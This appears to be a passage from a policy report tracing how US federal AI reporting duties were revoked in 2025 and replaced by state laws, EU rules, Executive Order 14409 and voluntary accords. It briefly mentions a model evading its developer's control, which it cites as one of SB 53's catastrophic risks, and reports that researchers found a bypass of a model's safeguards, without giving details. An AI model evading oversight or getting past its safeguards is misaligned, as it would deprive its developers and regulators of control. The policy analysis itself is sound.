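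Anthropic holds several security certifications that required outside audits, including one under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Such certifications show that a company runs an orderly security program, but not whether a determined attacker could steal its weights. Independent auditors also examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, which Anthropic did not describe in detail. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, the only shortfalls it listed were in testing, not security.

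The 2026 policy provides for a third party to review Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports can examine more, since the reports cover security and the reviewers see versions with few or no redactions. However, Anthropic requires external review of a report only if it covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and its public version omits important information.

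The methods and know-how that developers use to build better models are also worth stealing, because a rival that obtained them could train a comparable model without taking the original developer's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this knowledge. A spy may learn a valuable technique from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, without copying a large file. RAND identified 44 ways to steal such knowledge, and wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. That wording suggests outsiders can confirm little about these measures. The order did not list this knowledge among the things companies had to protect or report.

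## The revocation of January 2025 and what replaced the duties

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, by signing Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The new order cancelled 78 orders and memoranda from the Biden years. In its opening section, Trump objected to Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate, but gave no reason that concerned AI.

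Trump gave such reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It set a policy of sustaining and enhancing the country's "global AI dominance" and described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), a fact sheet from the same day, states more bluntly that Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" and requirements that would stifle private innovation. It does not mention the reporting duties specifically or estimate the cost of any requirement.

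The fact sheet also says that the order of 23 January revoked Biden's, but Trump had already revoked it. The January 23 order required three White House advisers, responsible for science, AI and national security, to review every action taken under the 2023 order and identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant all the exemptions the existing rules permitted in the meantime.

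### What ended and what survived

The revocation canceled the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce in Section 4.2(a), along with the order's thresholds and its interim list of red-team subjects. No company yet had a standing duty to send quarterly reports, because BIS had never issued the final rule that would have imposed one. The January 2024 survey was a one-time request.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act was unaffected, since a president cannot repeal a statute. Both of Trump's January orders include a clause preserving agencies' legal authority, and BIS kept the power that Obama's 2012 order had delegated. BIS could legally have sent AI developers another survey the following week, but the president's policy was an obstacle. It still has that authority while the Act remains in force.

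The answers that companies gave in 2024 also kept their legal protection, because the confidentiality rule is in section 705(d), not in the revoked order. Neither of the January orders directed BIS to destroy the answers.

Biden's order had also amended the 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The White House confirmed in a March 2025 letter to Congress that this emergency remained in effect. Commerce had relied on it when proposing its rule for cloud providers, so that legal basis survived too.

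### The fate of the proposed rule

A proposed rule has no legal force, so companies had no obligations under it. The revocation did not automatically cancel the proposal. Its text in the Federal Register cites three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, Obama's 2012 order and Biden's 2023 order. The first two remained in force. BIS could in principle have deleted the reference to Biden's order, rewritten the explanation and issued a final rule.

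Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), which appeared more than seven months after the revocation, reports that Commerce's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 still listed the rule at the final rule stage. This is weak evidence that BIS meant to finalize the rule. The rule was not among the items marked as new, so officials may have carried the entry over from the previous administration. Agencies also use the "final rule" heading for other final actions, which can include dropping a proposal.

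Later documents do not mention the AI reporting rule. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year names three main actions for BIS, on AI-related export controls, copper tariffs and drones. BIS also planned changes to the group of regulations that covers industrial surveys, where the AI reports would have belonged, but the statement's only example is the copper tariffs. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of a more recent agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the AI rule as planned, completed or withdrawn, but it covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission does not prove much.

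BIS does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal of the reporting proposal in the Federal Register, so the proposal is best described as abandoned but not withdrawn. By contrast, BIS announced that it had stopped enforcing another Biden-era measure, the January 2025 framework for exports of AI technology, and would formally rescind it. Rescission was necessary because the framework, unlike the reporting proposal, had already been adopted as a rule.

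The proposal's survival would be of little use to a future administration. The public comments date from October 2024, before any developer had released a model known to exceed the threshold, so BIS would almost certainly have to consult the public again before a court would accept a final rule.

### State laws in California and New York

California was the first state to require similar information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds fine-tuning and other later training to the original run's total. BIS had left open whether these stages should be counted together. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous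 year.

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. These are close to the three dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

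As signed, the law requires large developers to do four main things:

- publish a safety framework that covers testing, safeguards and the protection of unreleased model weights, and review it every year
- publish a report by the time they release a new model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
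- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury

A developer must also follow the framework it publishes. Companies had made such promises voluntarily since 2023, but California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 100 times the maximum fine under section 705, although SB 53 does not provide for prison sentences. Developers still write their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

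SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer need not report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. Developers also do not have to notify the state of planned training runs. Because the law uses the 10²⁶ threshold, its release reports would not cover most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The two laws have the same compute and revenue thresholds and similar duties to publish a framework. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee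 the law, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed with an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which KPMG's *Regulatory Recap* (2026) lists among the laws signed in July 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in state and international rules that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Published frameworks mostly explain how a company will treat its models in general, whereas the 2023 duties applied to particular models, including ones that did not exist yet.

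### Notice to the European Union

The nearest equivalent to the order's notice of training is now Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, which requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's introductory text, developers can know this before training ends because they have to allocate computing power in advance. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine companies for breaking it.

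American developers that offer their models in the EU must comply, so European officials may learn of a large American training run before the US government does. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the order's, so it should cover many models that BIS would have missed, though probably not one that a developer uses only internally in the United States.

Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models by the time they release it. The report covers the model's risks, the tests and the security measures. Together, the notice and the report are closer to the 2023 duties than anything in American law, but the US government does not receive them.

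### Executive Order 14409 and early access to models

The Trump administration began looking for its own early information in 2026. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) links this to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company initially gave it only to selected organizations. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

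Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The order sets up a voluntary program in which developers let the government examine certain new models before release. It expressly rules out licensing and preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model. The White House postponed the signing after industry complained of overregulation, and the final version allows 30 days.

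Accounts differ on when the 30 days of access start. Washington Technology places them before a model's public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places them before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which could be weeks earlier.

The program applies to "covered frontier models", a term the order did not define. Agencies had until 1 August to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models qualify. This avoids a major weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss small models that are good at hacking. But nobody can run the tests until a model exists, so a developer cannot tell from its training plans whether the model will qualify.

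Under Trump's order, the government asks companies for access to the model, whereas under Biden's it asked for the results of their own tests. Access is better in that government specialists can run tests that the developer did not think of or could not legally run. But Trump's order is narrower, since a model that gave serious help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify.

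The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift from AI safety to AI security between the two orders. That is a fair description of the orders as a whole, but it fits section 4.2(a) less well, because that section already covered sabotage, theft and cyberattacks. The service also says coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

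On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It told Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. According to press reports the firm cites, the department acted after another US company warned officials that researchers had found a bypass method, apparently for the models' safeguards.

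Commerce used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, which Anthropic then took offline, and reversed the decision weeks later, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). BIS, the Commerce bureau that administers these controls, would also have read the quarterly reports. The reports would have given it a way to ask Anthropic about its safeguards before restricting the models, although officials in a hurry might have acted the same way.

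### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". In December, Trump's AI task force set deadlines for the commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

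None of these steps is a report to the government. An outside auditor could still examine things that neither the state laws nor Executive Order 14409 covers well, such as whether a company's protection of its model weights works in practice. How much officials learn will depend on what the auditors may inspect and who reads their findings. The 2023 commitments to the White House were also voluntary, but the 2023 order followed just over three months later and required companies to report on some of the same subjects, whereas no comparable reporting duty supports the 2026 accord.

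### Where each kind of information goes now

The table sets the four kinds of information in section 4.2(a) against the main arrangements in place or about to start in December 2026.

| Information | Arrangement | Binding or voluntary | Confidential or public | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | EU AI Act | Binding | Confidential notice to the European Commission | Before or during training |
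| Weight security | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Binding | Public framework, with redactions | Not tied to a particular training run |
| Weight security | EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Confidential report to the AI Office | After training, by release |
| Red-team results | SB 53 release reports | Binding | Public summaries, with redactions | After training, by release |
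| Red-team results | SB 53 summaries on internal use | Binding | Confidential, to California | Usually after training |
| Red-team results | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Confidential access for federal agencies | After training, before release |
| Security and testing in general | Accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Depends on the terms of the audits | Auditors in place by 31 December 2026 |
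| Computing clusters | No equivalent | – | – | – |

Under the 2023 order, one federal department would have received all four kinds of information. The new arrangements divide them among state offices, federal security agencies, the European Commission and the public. Only the European notice is meant to arrive before training ends.

The lack of a duty to report clusters may matter less than it seems, because large data centers are hard to hide and Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the computing power of the biggest ones. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is using the machines or whether they are training a model, but the order did not require cluster owners to report that either.

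### Bills before Congress

No federal law had restored the duties by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would go further than the order did. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would do the most to restore the government's early knowledge of training runs. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably learn of a planned run without waiting for a quarterly email. They could also notice a test that the company had left out of its official results. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

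Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. This requirement is much stricter than a reporting duty, but the government would make its decision after the model was trained. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, which suggests they do not regard the current system as entirely voluntary.

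The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, and its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version with four colleagues in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Two years earlier, Obernolte had questioned Commerce Secretary Raimondo about using the Defense Production Act to require AI reports. A statute on AI would answer that objection because Congress would have granted the power explicitly.

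Federal legislation could also have removed some of the new state duties. Obernolte and Trahan had earlier released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could override three state laws on frontier developers. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

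### The case for ending the duties

The White House argued mainly that the order burdened companies. This argument is weak for the reporting duties, since the reports would have cost very little compared with a training run. It may be a fairer criticism of the rest of the order.

The competition argument has a similar problem, since developers did not need BIS approval. The administration's own request for 30 days with a new model is more likely to delay a release, although companies can refuse it.

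Security is a better reason. BIS would have collected the training plans, defenses and test results of every leading American developer in one place, and they could have leaked from there. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about the 2026 order, warning that sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

Compulsion was also arguably unnecessary. Ball and Frazier note that the leading developers already voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, test their models. They suggest a fixed period of two or three weeks for these tests before each release. A company that skipped them would face severe public criticism if criminals then used its model in a major cyberattack. The government got access to Mythos through negotiation, without any reporting duty.

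Ball and Frazier also doubt that the Defense Production Act could support compulsory vetting of models. They incorrectly describe Biden's order as requiring tests. They object mainly to making a company hand over a model, and they accept that Title VII of the Act lets the government gather information from companies, so their argument is weaker against a questionnaire.

Ball and Frazier present voluntary access as the best way for companies to avoid a mandatory system. This partly acknowledges a weakness, since the incentive depends on companies believing that the government might otherwise regulate them. Bullock made a more basic point in 2024, that voluntary commitments let a company share whatever it wants, whenever it wants. BIS could have chosen the questions and punished a refusal to answer. Relying on cooperation is therefore easier to justify for well-known developers that value their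 reputation in Washington than for a new company that does not.

### What the government no longer learns in time

The main drawback of the revocation is the loss of early notice. In this example, the hypothetical developer decides in March to start a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 1 September and finish it on 15 December. It releases the model in the United States and Europe on 1 March of the next year. The table shows when different officials would first have to be told about the model, or could expect to hear about it.

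| Date | Who learns of the model |
|---|---|
| 15 April | BIS, had the proposed rule been in force |
| Mid-September at the latest | The European Commission |
| 15 December | Training ends |
| 30 January | US federal agencies, if the model qualifies and the developer agrees to give access |
| 1 March | The public, from the report that California requires |

The federal government would learn of the model 290 days later than under the proposed rule, and only with the developer's consent. The gap would be somewhat shorter if the 30 days of access were counted from the model's release to trusted partners. California might also learn of the model a little earlier than the public if the developer used it internally and its next summary was due before the release.

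Those months matter most for security because, by 30 January, a foreign intelligence service could have tampered with the training data or stolen a copy of the weights. Agencies that examined only the finished model would probably not notice.

Early notice matters less for release decisions, since 30 days may be enough to find the most obvious cyber risks. It would have helped with slower preparations, such as finding biologists with security clearances or persuading software companies to patch their products before a powerful hacking model appeared. Ball and Frazier observe that developers often understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse do.

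The loss is smaller than it appears in the table if the dangerous models are below the threshold, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 were. BIS does not appear to have described any decision based on the 2024 survey. The argument for early notice is sound, but the government never ran the system long enough to show that officials would have used the extra time well.
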